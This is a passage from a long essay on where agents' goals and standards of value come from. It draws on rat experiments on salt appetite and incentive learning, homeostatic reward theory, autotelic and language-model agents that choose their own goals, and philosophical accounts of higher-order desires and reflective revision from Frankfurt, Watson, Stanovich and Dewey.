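In the normal state κ is 1, so log κ is 0 and a cue with a stored value of −2 stays at −2. If sodium shortage raises log κ to 5, the cue's value becomes +3. Multiplying −2 by a large κ would instead make the cue more repulsive. But if the brain added 5 to every stored value, a cue for an electric shock could become attractive too. The model therefore needs some way to pick out the cues that predict salt. Dayan and Berridge acknowledge that the model describes the change without explaining how the brain produces it.

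The rescoring probably depends on old, inherited circuits. Dayan and Berridge cite a 1982 experiment in which rats without a neocortex, the outer layer of the brain that supports much flexible learning, still revalued what they had learned about salt when they developed an appetite for it. Byrnes's competing explanation is that the rats may at times have eaten slightly salty food when they were slightly short of sodium, and generalised from that. He considers this less likely but worth testing.

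The salt experiment also does not show that the rats planned anything. Approaching the lever gained them nothing, since it was not salty and pressing it had never delivered salt. The rats revalued an outcome they expected, which is less than choosing an action to obtain it.

### Why the salt cue changed and the lever did not

Before the salt-lever experiment, Dickinson and Balleine (1994) proposed in *Motivational control of goal-directed action* that bodily needs affect cues and actions through separate mechanisms. In their account, a cue's influence depends directly on whether its outcome suits the animal's current need, while an action's outcome keeps its old value until the animal has consumed it in the new state.

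Byrnes thinks that the delay before the outcome matters more than the difference between cues and actions. In his theory, inherited circuits can revalue an outcome only if learned predictors forecast a specific bodily reaction to it, and these forecasts fade quickly with delay and distraction. In Robinson and Berridge's experiment, the lever stayed out for eight seconds and the salt arrived as soon as it withdrew, whereas a rat that presses a lever for food still has to walk to the food tray and push open a flap.

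Balleine's experiments with rats provide some evidence for this. Rats that had learned the task while hungry and had never eaten the food while full still pressed the lever often when tested full, but did not then open the flap. Rats that had learned the task while full pressed slowly when tested hungry, but opened the flap often. Each group, without any change in hunger, valued the food from memory at the lever and by current need at the flap. The smell of food near the flap might have contributed to this difference, but a later study found the same pattern more systematically. Incentive learning mattered more for distant consequences than for almost immediate ones.

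Dickinson noticed the effect in himself on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine and vomited that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and set out to find more watermelon. He felt sick only when he came close enough to see it, and he gagged when he put some in his mouth.

An experiment by Dickinson and a colleague in 1983 makes it less likely that brains simply handle salt differently from sugar or food pellets. In simplified form, rats lived for a time in a cage with salt water behind one door and plain water behind another. For some rats, pressing a lever opened the salt-water door, and the plain-water door opened by itself from time to time. For the rest, the lever opened the plain-water door and the salt-water door opened by itself. The experimenters then sealed the doors, disconnected the lever and made the rats short of sodium. Both groups pressed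 the lever equally often, though rats with more experience of salt water in that cage pressed more. Their need for sodium made them more active in a place they associated with salt, but did not make them choose the action that had produced it.

Nathaniel Daw and colleagues propose that the planner does take account of the new need. In their account, a rat in an unfamiliar state can estimate the food's new value but is unsure of it, so an older habit controls its behaviour instead. Tasting the food removes the uncertainty. Dayan and Berridge consider the question open. The behaviour at the flap fits either account, since a rat might also be more certain about an outcome that is only a step away.

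If Dickinson and Balleine are right, an inherited system supplies the criterion in both kinds of experiment, but at different times. It scored the expected salt when the lever appeared, but it scored the sugar solution while the rat was drinking. The rat later planned from its memory of that score. This arrangement may work well enough in ordinary life, because a rat gets thirsty every day and has many chances to learn what drinks are worth in that state, but it may face a serious sodium shortage only once, when a mistake could kill it.

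It is less clear how the brain carries out the rescoring. Robinson and Berridge found heightened activity in regions that produce or receive dopamine, especially when the salt lever and the sodium shortage occurred together. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) also reports that dopamine neurons respond to salt differently depending on the animal's sodium balance. But blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, one of the main regions these neurons connect to, left the appetite for salt intact. That finding concerns the appetite for salt itself, so dopamine could still help make a learned cue attractive.

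### Reward as movement towards a set point

Juechems and Summerfield (2019) point out in *Where does value come from?* that nothing in an animal's natural environment awards points the way the program does in a video game. The animal senses an apple's taste, just as it senses the apple's colour, and its brain has to work out what the taste is worth. They call this the "reward paradox".

Homeostatic reinforcement learning, a theory by Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin, offers a solution for bodily needs. It develops Clark Hull's argument from the 1940s that animals act to reduce drives such as hunger, and takes primary reward to be movement towards a bodily set point. If we measure distance by its square, and the set point for energy is 10, then:

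reward = (10 − level before)² − (10 − level after)²

For a meal that adds 4 units, the reward depends on how hungry the animal is:

| Level before | Level after | Calculation | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 8 | 36 − 4 | 32 |
| 6 | 10 | 16 − 0 | 16 |
| 8 | 12 | 4 − 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 13 | 1 − 9 | −8 |

If d is the animal's shortfall and K is the size of the meal, the reward is d² − (d − K)², which simplifies to K(2d − K). The meal is rewarding only when the shortfall is more than half the size of the meal, so a single fixed rule can make the same food attractive to a hungry animal and unpleasant to a full one. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* (2020) applies a similar idea to salt, which has positive utility when the body is short of sodium and negative utility when it is not.

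With several needs, the theory treats the body's state as a point in a space with one dimension for each need. Suppose an animal is 3 units short of both food and water. Its straight-line distance from its set point is √18, or about 4.24. One unit of each reduces that distance to √8, or about 2.83, for a reward of 1.41. Two units of food alone reduce it only to √10, or about 3.16, for a reward of 1.08. The theory therefore predicts that animals in need of both will prefer a mixture.

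These formulas explain how a meal's reward can change with need while the animal eats it, but not how the animal values a meal it only imagines. A planner that put its current shortfall into the formula would have adjusted its lever pressing as soon as it became hungry or thirsty, but the rats in the incentive-learning experiments did not.

The theory also does not account for everything animals find rewarding. Juechems and Summerfield note that animals continue to eat after experimenters have put food directly into their stomachs. They accept that some behaviour depends on liking alone, regardless of how far the animal is from a set point.

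### What pleasant and unpleasant feelings represent

People often compare plans by how they feel when they picture each one, and they generally choose the one that feels best overall. In *On Valence*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers (2023) asks what the pleasant or unpleasant component of these feelings, which he calls valence, represents.

On one theory, valence is a command about the experience itself: "more of this!" or "less of this!" Carruthers argues instead that it represents how good or bad something is for the organism in evolutionary terms. The organism needs no concept of goodness for this, roughly as people can sense which of two crowds is larger without counting. Natural selection has fixed the value of some things, such as eating when hungry or, in humans, signs of being liked. Other things acquire valence through learning.

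He mainly argues that valence affects decisions the way it does because it carries information about adaptive value. Several current theories of mental representation hold that a signal represents whatever information explains its role in this way. Once we accept that, he says, supposing that valence also contains a command explains nothing further. He also points out that the brain regions most closely linked to valence differ from those that plan movements, where one would expect to find commands. And people stare at a gruesome accident, although a command of "less of this!" should make them look away.

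The argument from the accident is the weakest of these. Carruthers himself holds that emotional reactions trigger urges to act that are separate from valence, so a defender of the command theory could say that one of those urges makes people stare. The main argument is stronger, but it persuades only someone who accepts that kind of theory of representation.

If Carruthers is right, a feeling can be wrong about its object, as the pleasant taste of saccharin would be. But the standard of correctness is adaptive value, and a person who learned that a pleasure was accurate by that standard could still ask whether to pursue it.

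Carruthers also says that scientists increasingly regard valence as a common scale for intuitive choices. In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) doubt that brains usually put options on a common scale. A very thirsty person offered an orange or a car can take the orange without calculating what either is worth. Brain activity that rises with an option's value might instead reflect attention or preparation to act. People can also consistently prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No single set of scores can produce these preferences, because A would have to score higher than itself.

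Hayden and Niv suggest that brains often learn directly what to do, or compare options one feature at a time and stop when a feature is enough to choose between them. Either method could replace the planner's U with a simpler criterion, but the origin of that criterion would still need explaining, because something has to determine which actions the brain learns to favour or which feature it checks first.

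### Set points for money and careers

Juechems and Summerfield extend the homeostatic theory from bodily needs to human goals. They propose that people learn new set points for things like financial security, moral worth and professional status, and that progress towards any of these is rewarding. A student who decides to become a lawyer can then judge each step by whether it brings her closer to that goal, without having to compare every possible career path by its total future reward.

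The behaviour of New York taxi drivers fits this proposal. A 1997 study found that they tended to work until they had earned a certain amount and then go home, even on days with plenty of customers. Someone who wanted to maximise earnings for a given number of hours would work longer on those days and stop early on slow ones.

Juechems and Summerfield also describe a brain-imaging experiment in which people stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants. On each turn they chose between offers of the two animals, and their earnings depended on whichever animal they had fewer of. People considered both the size of the offers and the current imbalance. Activity in one region at the front of the brain tracked the imbalance, and activity in another tracked how much a choice corrected it. This is only modest support for the theory, because the experimenters paid people to keep the numbers balanced.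 Someone who only wanted the money would also have tried to correct the imbalance, even with no set point for elephants.

Juechems and Summerfield think it safe to assume that the set points for hunger and thirst are innate, but they recognise that this does not explain a desire to climb a mountain or become a lawyer. In standard reinforcement learning, an agent adopts a goal because it expects the goal to bring reward. If reward is itself progress towards a goal, this explanation is circular. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that some goals begin as means to simpler ones and that others come from friends or advertising. They admit that they do not know how people set goals, and suspect that the process is partly arbitrary.

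## Goals an agent sets for itself

Juechems and Summerfield could not explain how people come to have goals such as climbing a mountain or pursuing a career in law. Computer scientists have built simpler agents that set their own goals, and researchers can inspect how those agents do it.

### Making a goal and a test for reaching it

In *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) call agents that set their own goals *autotelic*, from the Greek words for "self" and "end". They define a goal as a compact representation paired with a function that measures how far the agent has achieved the goal. An agent with only the representation could pursue a goal but could not detect when it had achieved it.

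Suppose a robot arm sits at a table with a red block on it. An autotelic arm would go round this loop:

1. It looks at the table and draws a goal from the range of goals it can represent, such as having the block in the far left corner.
2. It sets up a test for that goal. For example, the reward is 1 if the block is within 2 cm of the corner and 0 otherwise.
3. It tries to reach the goal and stores a record of the attempt.
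4. It learns from its stored attempts, using its own tests to reward them.
5. It updates its estimate of how well it does at each goal, and uses the estimates to choose the next one.

In step 4, the arm can learn from failed attempts. If the block ended up in the middle of the table, the arm can count the attempt as a success at a different goal, "block in the middle". Colas and colleagues report that this method, called hindsight learning, greatly reduces the experience an agent needs.

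While the arm is moving the block into the corner, its evaluator, the U in the planner's formula, is a test of whether the block is there. Nobody gave the arm this goal, and a few minutes later it may use a different test.

### Choosing goals by learning progress

In step 5, the arm needs some way to choose. If it chose at random, it would spend much of its practice on goals that were trivial or impossible. Some designers make agents prefer goals of intermediate difficulty, and others make them prefer novel ones. In 2007, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan suggested rewarding agents for improvement in their own competence, or *learning progress*. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, define it as the change in the probability of success:

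progress on g = P(success at g now) − P(success at g some time ago)

Ideally, the agent would choose goals by how much more practice will improve its skills. It can't measure that in advance, so it uses past progress instead. Many designers also use the absolute value of progress, so that an agent returns to skills it is losing. The table applies this rule to four invented goals, dividing practice among them in proportion to progress.

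| Goal | Earlier success | Success now | Progress, ignoring sign | Share of practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stack two blocks | 20% | 50% | 0.30 | 60% |
| Touch a block | 95% | 95% | 0 | 0% |
| Open the drawer | 90% | 70% | 0.20 | 40% |
| Make a tossed coin land heads | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0% |

The agent is much better at touching a block than at stacking two, but it practises stacking because it is improving at it. Once it can stack blocks reliably, it will stop improving and move on to another goal. A rule that favoured intermediate difficulty would rate a coin toss as highly as stacking, although practice would not help with the coin toss.

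Past progress is a poor guide to goals that have just come within reach, because they show no progress until the agent happens to try them. Choosing some goals at random helps the agent find them. Gaven and colleagues built an agent that chooses all its goals at random at first and a fifth of them at random by the end.

This agent uses a language model to practise written instructions in a text world called Little-Zoo. Testing the agent repeatedly on every instruction would be slow, so it learns to predict its chance of success from the language model's internal representation of an instruction. Success at one instruction therefore raises its estimate for similar ones. To calculate progress, it compares its current predictions with those of an older copy of the predictor. It mastered every goal in Little-Zoo, whereas agents using earlier methods failed unless experts had first sorted the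 goals into groups.

### Language models left without a task

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) let their agents choose goals without a formula. They connected a coding assistant running on the language model Claude Opus 4.7 to a body on a simulated island with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Thirteen copies each spent 30 hours there. The island and the conversation reset every hour, but each agent kept its own notes. The instructions mentioned no task and told the agents to continue "doing whatever you want to do".

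The agents climbed hills, built towers, laid out star maps and bowled a rock at cubes. They also made up their own tests of success. One agent celebrated a record of 50 juggling cycles, then noticed that the cycles had been too quick to include real catches. It cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules.

Some of this play was useful later. When Cloos and colleagues asked the agents to get as many objects as possible onto the island's highest point, the experienced agents averaged 10.3 objects and newcomers averaged 3.5. Six agents had discovered that objects fly much higher when thrown in mid-jump, which the island's designers had not known.

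Changing the model affected the variety of the agents' activities more than changing the instructions did. A file in each agent's workspace described it as curious and easily bored, but five further agents without the file, and with a shorter prompt, took up a similar range of activities. Agents running on GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.6 did far fewer kinds of things, even with the file.

In a more controlled setting, language models explored much less. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with 175 people in a potion-brewing game. On each of 144 turns, the player chose one of six potions as a goal and then guessed the recipe. The people were not paid extra for learning recipes, yet they gradually explored and learned, each in a different way. Most models either found one recipe and kept using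 it or performed poorly, and repeated runs of the same model were very similar.

The two studies used mostly different models, and a list of six potions leaves an agent less room to invent goals than an island does. In both, though, behaviour depended heavily on the model and only a little on the persona in the prompt. Telling two of the potion-brewing models to act like the student participants brought only limited improvement. How these agents choose goals therefore seems to depend largely on the underlying model's training.

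### Arbitrary images that work as rewards

People can also treat an outcome as rewarding just because it is the current goal. In *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes*, McDougle, Ballard and colleagues (2021) showed that people could learn which actions to take when images they had never seen before replaced rewards. The images produced reward-like signals in the brain's dopamine circuits, and frontal regions involved in deliberate control may have helped shape those signals.

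In *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2026) investigated the downsides of this ability. Participants had to learn which of three keys to press for each of six pictures. In some blocks, a correct press earned "+1". In others, each turn began with two abstract patterns, one labelled "Goal" and the other "Nongoal", and a correct press made the goal pattern appear. The patterns had no history of leading to food, money or points, so temporal-difference learning could not have given them value beforehand.

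The 54 participants in the first experiment learned from the patterns, but less well than from points. The more goal patterns a block used, from one to four, the worse they learned. They recognised the goal pattern about equally well throughout, so the difficulty was not in telling success from failure. Molinaro and Collins think keeping a goal in mind uses working memory that people also need for learning.

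A second experiment, with 51 participants, used four goal shapes in every block. In some blocks a simple rule covered all four, such as every goal shape being filled in. In others, participants had to consider colour, shape and filling together. They learned better when a simple rule was available, although nobody had told them to look for one. Molinaro and Collins propose that people compress a set of goals into a rule and eventually store it in long-term memory, where it takes less effort to use.

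A goal can also reverse which option a person looks for. In *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates* (2019), Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav asked people to pick sometimes the best option in a set and sometimes the worst. Choices and brain activity depended mainly on how well an option fitted the current goal. The researchers still detected separate signals of expected reward, so the older criterion persisted alongside the temporary one.

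These experiments show that a few words can give a person a new criterion within seconds, without any history of reward, though the participants presumably had their own reasons for going along with the experimenters. Someone else named the goal in every case, so the experiments do not show where a person gets a goal when nobody supplies one.

### Games written as scoring programs

In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) studied goals that people make up. They put participants in a simulated child's bedroom full of toys and asked them to invent a single-player game. They collected 98 games and translated each into a short program that calculates a score from a record of what a player did. One game involved throwing a block from the rug onto the desk without leaving the rug or breaking anything on the desk.

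These programs are achievement tests like the robot arm's, but with more elaborate conditions. Davidson and colleagues found 126 distinct structures in the programs, ignoring which objects were involved. The five most common accounted for 47.5% of all occurrences, while half of the 126 appeared only once. People seem to build new games mostly from familiar pieces and occasionally add one of their own. They also follow physical common sense, so nobody proposed stacking balls, for example.

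Davidson and colleagues then built a model that invents games by altering and recombining programs. It scores each program with a weighted sum of 89 features. The researchers set the weights by training the model to score human games above randomly damaged copies. The model keeps a new program if the program outscores the existing one of the same general kind, or if none of that kind exists yet.

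When 100 people rated a selection of games, they could not reliably distinguish the model's games from human ones when both were of the same general kind. They found the model's games of entirely new kinds harder to understand, less fun and less human-like. One of these combined throwing golf balls with placing blocks, for no obvious reason. Recombination can produce an enormous number of goals, but an agent still needs a way to tell which are worth pursuing.

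### Choosing a goal and pursuing it

People may use different standards before and after they commit to a goal. O'Reilly, Hazy and colleagues (2014) propose in *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* that the brain weighs costs and benefits carefully when it selects a goal, but that progress towards it dominates once the person is pursuing it. For example, someone on a long flight may struggle to decide what to do, then start a game of solitaire and play for hours. Each card placed feels rewarding, even if the player would never have judged the hours well spent.

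In this theory, commitment is useful because constant second thoughts would prevent people from finishing anything. People may give up after a long time without progress, and they judge in a more balanced way again when they make their next choice. A viewer may regret watching a bad film to the end. O'Reilly and colleagues support the theory with a computer model and findings about the brain, but they admit that the everyday observations behind it are anecdotal.

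If O'Reilly and colleagues are right, the solitaire player's enthusiasm is weak evidence that the game met a standard the player would otherwise endorse. To learn why someone has a goal, we have to look at the moment of selection. They also claim that people find it unpleasant to have no active goal, which would give people a reason to adopt some goal before they had a particular one in mind.

### Where the rule for choosing goals comes from

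The robot arm's corner test is a criterion that no one gave it. The arm chose that goal because it was making progress there, but only its designers compared learning progress with other ways of choosing goals. The corner test is C0 and learning progress is C1, so the regress continues through the designers.

Their decision affects which goals the arm will pursue. Akakzia and colleagues multiplied progress by the agent's failure rate to favour goals it had not mastered. In the table above, this would raise the share of practice for stacking blocks from 60% to about 71%, because stacking would score 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.15 and the drawer 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.06.

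Designers usually give an agent more than a rule for choosing goals. Colas and colleagues call any agent that selects its own goals autotelic, but most of the systems they surveyed started with ready-made goal representations or tests of success. In Little-Zoo, the designers provided the instructions, the test of success and the rule for choosing goals.

People's curiosity probably has an inherited basis too, as the experiments on evolved rewards for exploration suggest. A child who invents a game may be acting on an inborn liking for novelty or for getting better at things. If the child learned that liking instead, the learning relied on an earlier reward.

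A goal drawn at random could end the regress immediately, because no evaluation selected it. But something must still make the agent pursue the goal it draws, and something must determine which goals it can draw.

### Goals that the rule might not predict

Defenders of self-generated goals can reply that this argument overstates how much the rule explains. Davidson and colleagues mention Gareth Wild, who set out to park in every space of a supermarket car park. Someone who knew that people enjoy novelty and progress could not have predicted that goal. It depended on cars, supermarkets and the idea of completing a set, none of which an inherited rule contains.

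Language lets an agent set itself a huge range of goals. Colas and colleagues describe an agent, IMAGINE, that learns descriptions of goals from a social partner, finds templates in them and swaps the words to form goals it has never experienced. With 12 verbs and 50 objects, such an agent could form 600 simple goals, and 360,000 of the form "do this, then that". Colas and colleagues expect that agents living among people could learn to represent goals that matter in human society.

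This reply defeats the idea that an inherited rule already contains everything an agent will ever want, but it is less effective against the regress. A judge who always gives the prize to the shortest novel could not predict the winner's plot, but the judge's preference still explains why that novel won. Similarly, a liking for novelty could explain why someone chose an idea that came from culture. If the standard for choosing also came from culture, it has a history among other people, and the regress continues through that history.

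Unpredictable goals therefore don't show that an agent has gone beyond its rule. The thirteen island agents started out identical but developed very different habits, which a random number generator could also cause. A better experiment would give two groups of agents the same rule and the same experience but different vocabularies. If their goals differed in line with the words they knew, language would be supplying part of the goals' content. To test this in people, researchers could fit a rule based on progress, novelty and competence to someone's early choices, then check whether information about the person's culture improved predictions of later ones.

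The most convincing evidence would be a goal that replaced the rule as the agent's standard for selecting goals. The agent would keep returning to this goal after it had stopped offering progress, novelty or a chance to show competence, and would choose other goals because they served it. It would have to return to the goal when making a fresh choice, since O'Reilly and colleagues would expect anyone to persist in the middle of a task. Even so, the agent would first have acquired the goal through an earlier rule or by accident.

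One of the island agents came close to setting its own goal. It drew a figure on the ground with its cubes in each of 25 consecutive hours, even though every hour began with a new conversation. But each time it read through a list of its earlier figures and chose one that wasn't on it, so a preference for novelty could explain its choices. Its notes also included the false claim that jumping was useless for climbing, which left it with fewer other things to do.

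## Revising one's own standards by reflection

People sometimes examine their own standards as well as their options. A man who notices how much he enjoys winning arguments may ask whether he wants to be someone who enjoys that, and try to change. He is then evaluating one of his own criteria, and he needs something to evaluate it by.

### Desires about desires

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) gives an influential account of the ability to reflect on one's own desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some first-order desire. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel their craving in order to understand them, without wanting to take the drug. Frankfurt calls a second-order desire a *second-order volition* when the person wants the first-order desire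 to be the one that moves him to act.

Frankfurt illustrates the idea with three addicts who have the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict also wants to abstain, and he wants to act on that desire rather than the craving. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to revive it if it faded. The third, whom Frankfurt calls a *wanton*, has no preference about which of his desires moves him.

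A wanton may reason well about how to get the drug. A planner that ranks actions by U and never evaluates whether U should be different is a wanton in this sense, however good its simulator is. Frankfurt counted all non-human animals and very young children as wantons, and he made second-order volitions essential to being a person.

Frankfurt was writing about free will and set few conditions on how people form second-order volitions. These volitions may be capricious and need not express a moral view. His account therefore does not explain why the unwilling addict sides with abstinence.

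Frankfurt's hierarchy of desires also allows a regress, because a person can have a third-order desire about a second-order one, and so on. Frankfurt saw no theoretical limit to the series, though common sense or fatigue usually stops it. He thought people could also stop it without being arbitrary. If someone wants without reservation to be moved by the desire to concentrate on his work, this commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, and he can properly say that no further question arises.

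### Watson's objection

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, replied that second-order volitions are just more desires, so they only add more competitors to a conflict. Suppose the unwilling addict also has a second-order desire to stop struggling and give in. His second-order desires now conflict, and if he does not care which of them wins, he is a wanton about them. Watson argued that appealing to the addict's decisive commitment does not help if this only means that he refuses to move to higher-order desires, a refusal Watson called arbitrary.

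Watson distinguished desiring something from valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face without seeing anything good in doing so. A person's values are the ends and principles he would describe, in a calm and honest moment, as defining a good life. Upbringing can leave someone desiring things he does not value. For example, a man who was taught as a child that divorce is always wicked may still recoil from it after concluding that nothing justifies staying married.

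This explains how the addict's wish to abstain can have a standing that his craving lacks, since only the wish expresses what he thinks is worthwhile. But we can still ask where his idea of a good life came from. According to Watson, the addict can reject some of his ends and principles only from the standpoint of others that he keeps. If he rejected them all at once, he would have no standpoint left and would lose his identity as an agent.

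### Whether a decision can end the series

Frankfurt answered Watson in the essay "Identification and Wholeheartedness". According to *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* (Peeters, 2016), Frankfurt conceded that his earlier talk of decisive commitment was "terribly obscure" and tried to clarify it with an analogy to arithmetic. Someone who has added up some figures could keep checking the total forever. But once his results agree and he has no reason to expect a different one, it is not arbitrary for him to stop. Similarly, a person can stop examining a desire when he finds no conflict and expects none.

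If a desire survives reflection, how much reason that gives a person to trust it depends on whether the reflection could have exposed a mistake. Suppose someone gets a calculation wrong one time in ten, through random slips that are equally likely to produce any of ten wrong answers. Two attempts will both be right with probability 0.81 and will give the same wrong answer with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, so if the answers agree, the chance that they are wrong is only about one in 800. But someone who believes that 7 × 8 is 54 will get the same wrong answer every time, and the agreement will not reveal the error. A person who examines a desire using values from the same upbringing that produced it may be in a similar position.

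In his lecture notes *Identification*, Holton (2009) raises two other doubts. First, people can decide that no more checking is warranted while suspecting that they will later change their minds. Second, the analogy with checking an answer fits badly when desires conflict, as the unwilling addict's do. In such cases, Frankfurt held, the person makes one desire fully his own and turns its rival into an "outlaw", which looks more like taking sides than confirming an answer.

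In 1992 Frankfurt changed his account again and appealed to satisfaction, which Peeters quotes him as defining by "the absence of any tendency or inclination to alter its condition". This avoids the regress because a satisfied person needs no further desire to approve of his satisfaction. However, someone could reach the same state through exhaustion, or because he has never come across an alternative. Frankfurt (2005) wrote that reason and love give people decisive motivations. Love, at least, rarely comes from comparing options.

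Frankfurt is right that people can have a reason to stop questioning a standard, so Watson's charge of arbitrariness is too strong against someone who has looked for a conflict and found none. But a reason to stop questioning a standard does not explain how the person came to have it. One person may settle on honesty and another, just as decisively, on fame. To explain the difference, we would have to look at what each cared about before the questioning began.

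### Repairing a boat at sea

Both of Frankfurt's later answers try to show why nobody needs to keep appealing to higher-order desires. The psychologist Keith Stanovich denies that the highest order has any special status. His book *Rationality and the Reflective Mind*, excerpted in the forum post *Stanovich on CEV*, describes John, a smoker who would prefer not to want cigarettes. John can compare this second-order preference with his preference for smoking. If the second-order preference matters more to him, he has an added reason to join a programme to quit smoking or to avoid smoky bars. If smoking matters more, his wish to be free of the craving may gradually fade.

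John could bring his preferences into agreement by giving up either cigarettes or his objection to them, so the goal of agreement alone doesn't determine which he should give up. Stanovich calls bringing preferences into agreement "rational integration", a term he borrows from the philosopher Robert Nozick. The struggle to do this can make people's choices less consistent. Stanovich suggests that this is one reason humans break the axioms of rational choice more often than bees, which have no such conflict.

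According to Stanovich, philosophers have tended to treat a person's highest-order desire as the true self. He prefers an image from the philosopher Otto Neurath, in which sailors have to repair their boat at sea. They can replace any rotten plank, but only while standing on others. In the same way, a person can judge any of their standards by the others. Stanovich warns that the standards they rely on may also be faulty, because a higher-order judgement might come from an idea that has spread widely but harms the people who hold it.

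This account accepts that standards are judged by other standards in a circle, but an agent needs some initial standards before it can revise any. Stanovich looks for the origin of these initial standards in biology and culture. In *Rationality, Bias, Politics, and AI*, he writes that people have to use hypothetical reasoning to criticise goals that came from their genes and from ideas they picked up, or they may end up pursuing goals that are not their own.

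An agent also needs a motive to start revising its standards. In *Higher-order preferences and the master rationality motive* (2008), Stanovich separates the ability to represent a different set of preferences from the motive to criticise one's own. Nobody could have first acquired that motive by criticising their own preferences, because they would already have needed it to begin.

One reader of the forum post suggested that people test their preferences against the world by asking whether smoking is bad and whether people who prefer not to smoke tend to do well. Another replied that what counts as "doing well" depends on values.

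### Testing ends by pursuing them

The philosopher John Dewey defended a test of this kind in *Theory of Valuation* (1939). In his account, a desire arises when something in a person's situation is lacking or has gone wrong. The person then forms an "end-in-view", a result he expects to fix the problem, and works towards it. Afterwards he can compare what he got, and what he gave up for it, with what he expected. Suppose a lonely man seeks promotion because he thinks that respect will bring him company. If he is promoted and ends up lonelier than before, he has learned something about whether promotion was worth seeking, as well as about how to get it.

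Dewey thought it a mistake to value an end separately from the means of reaching it. He illustrated this with Charles Lamb's comic tale about people who discover roast pork when a house with pigs inside burns down. They like the taste so much that they keep building houses, putting pigs in them and setting them on fire. Dewey argued that this would not be absurd if the pork had a fixed value that did not depend on how they obtained it.

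Dewey also considered the objection that his view leads to a regress, since every end would need testing as a means to some further end. He replied that the testing can stop when an end supplies what was lacking in the situation that prompted it. This describes well how people stop deliberating, but something must first make the situation feel lacking. Loneliness hurts a person who has no theory about what a good life contains, so Dewey's test relies on a reaction that the person did not choose.

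In *Practical Induction* (1997), the philosopher Elijah Millgram argued that people learn what matters from experience, much as they learn facts. Someone tries a new activity, finds it unexpectedly rewarding or hollow, and generalises from there. Millgram treats pleasure as a sign that something is worth pursuing. In a later essay, "On Being Bored Out of Your Mind", he similarly treats boredom as a prompt to change one's goals. People who could only look for means to their existing ends would cope badly when circumstances changed and those ends stopped being worth pursuing.

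Rats learned in a comparable way how much a sugar solution was worth to them when thirsty, by drinking it while thirsty. People's conclusions go much further beyond the experience, so they can be wrong in more ways. For example, three dull evenings at one chess club are poor evidence about chess. Feelings are also good evidence only if they tend to go with what matters, and checking this requires other judgements about what matters. Even so, unlike a circle of standards, experience can surprise people with a reaction that their present principles would not have predicted.

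### Status, honesty and friendship

Suppose a woman prizes status, honesty and friendship, and her standards keep pulling her in different directions. She decides to compare them two at a time and discard the one that matters less. She makes these judgements:

- She puts honesty above status, because she would rather admit a mistake than be admired for work she got wrong.
- She puts friendship above honesty, because she would lie to protect a friend.
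- She puts status above friendship, because she would leave her friends behind for a prestigious job in another city.

The result depends on where she starts:

| First comparison | She discards | Second comparison | She keeps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status and honesty | Status | Honesty and friendship | Friendship |
| Honesty and friendship | Honesty | Friendship and status | Status |
| Friendship and status | Friendship | Status and honesty | Honesty |

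Each result is stable because she has no rival standard left. Which of the three she reaches could depend on an accident, such as which conflict came up first that week. Holton uses the same pattern, with letters in place of values, to argue that decisions as Frankfurt describes them may fail to produce even the appearance of consistency without arbitrariness.

This example depends on a cycle in her judgements. If she ranked honesty above friendship, friendship above status, and honesty above status, she would end with honesty whatever order she compared them in. She could also notice the cycle and change one of the three judgements, but she would need some standard for deciding which one.

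The order in which she revises her standards can matter even without a cycle. Suppose she has no settled preference between status and honesty, and friendship fits with either. If she begins by judging her life by honesty, her social climbing embarrasses her, so she gives it up and keeps honesty and friendship. If she begins with status, her honesty looks like a handicap, so she gives that up and keeps status and friendship. Either way, she could later approve of the change by her new standards, so her approval would be weak evidence that she took the better route.

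People rarely discard a standard this cleanly. Peeters recounts the philosopher David Velleman's argument about the Rat Man, a patient of Freud's who both loved and hated his father. The patient acknowledged only the love, which Velleman argues kept the hatred alive and made him ill. Velleman thinks Frankfurt's advice to separate oneself from an unwanted desire risks the same result. Frankfurt replied that people can reject a desire without hiding it from themselves. That answers the comparison with repression, but the woman's desire for status could still influence whom she invites to dinner, even if she openly rejects it.

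Her starting point also limits where she can end up. If her temperament had never led her to value friendship, she would have had only one comparison to make and would have kept honesty. Experience could add another standard if, say, she tried teaching and found that it absorbed her. But she would discover this through her reactions to teaching and then weigh it against standards she already had. Reflection can therefore remove an inherited standard, as it removes status on two of the three routes in the table, but the outcome depends partly on her other inherited standards.

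Some philosophers have hoped that ideal reflection would lead everyone to the same standards. Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) relied on the idea that fully rational people would converge in what they want. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), Smith asks again whether reasoning can show that someone is wrong to want a thing for its own sake. He now thinks the earlier book answered this wrongly, and he looks for a better answer in what it is to be an agent. If all agents had reason to hold certain standards simply because they are agents, people with different histories might reach those standards by reflection. This could justify the standards, but each person would still have reached them from some earlier starting point.

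### Street's argument about evolution and value

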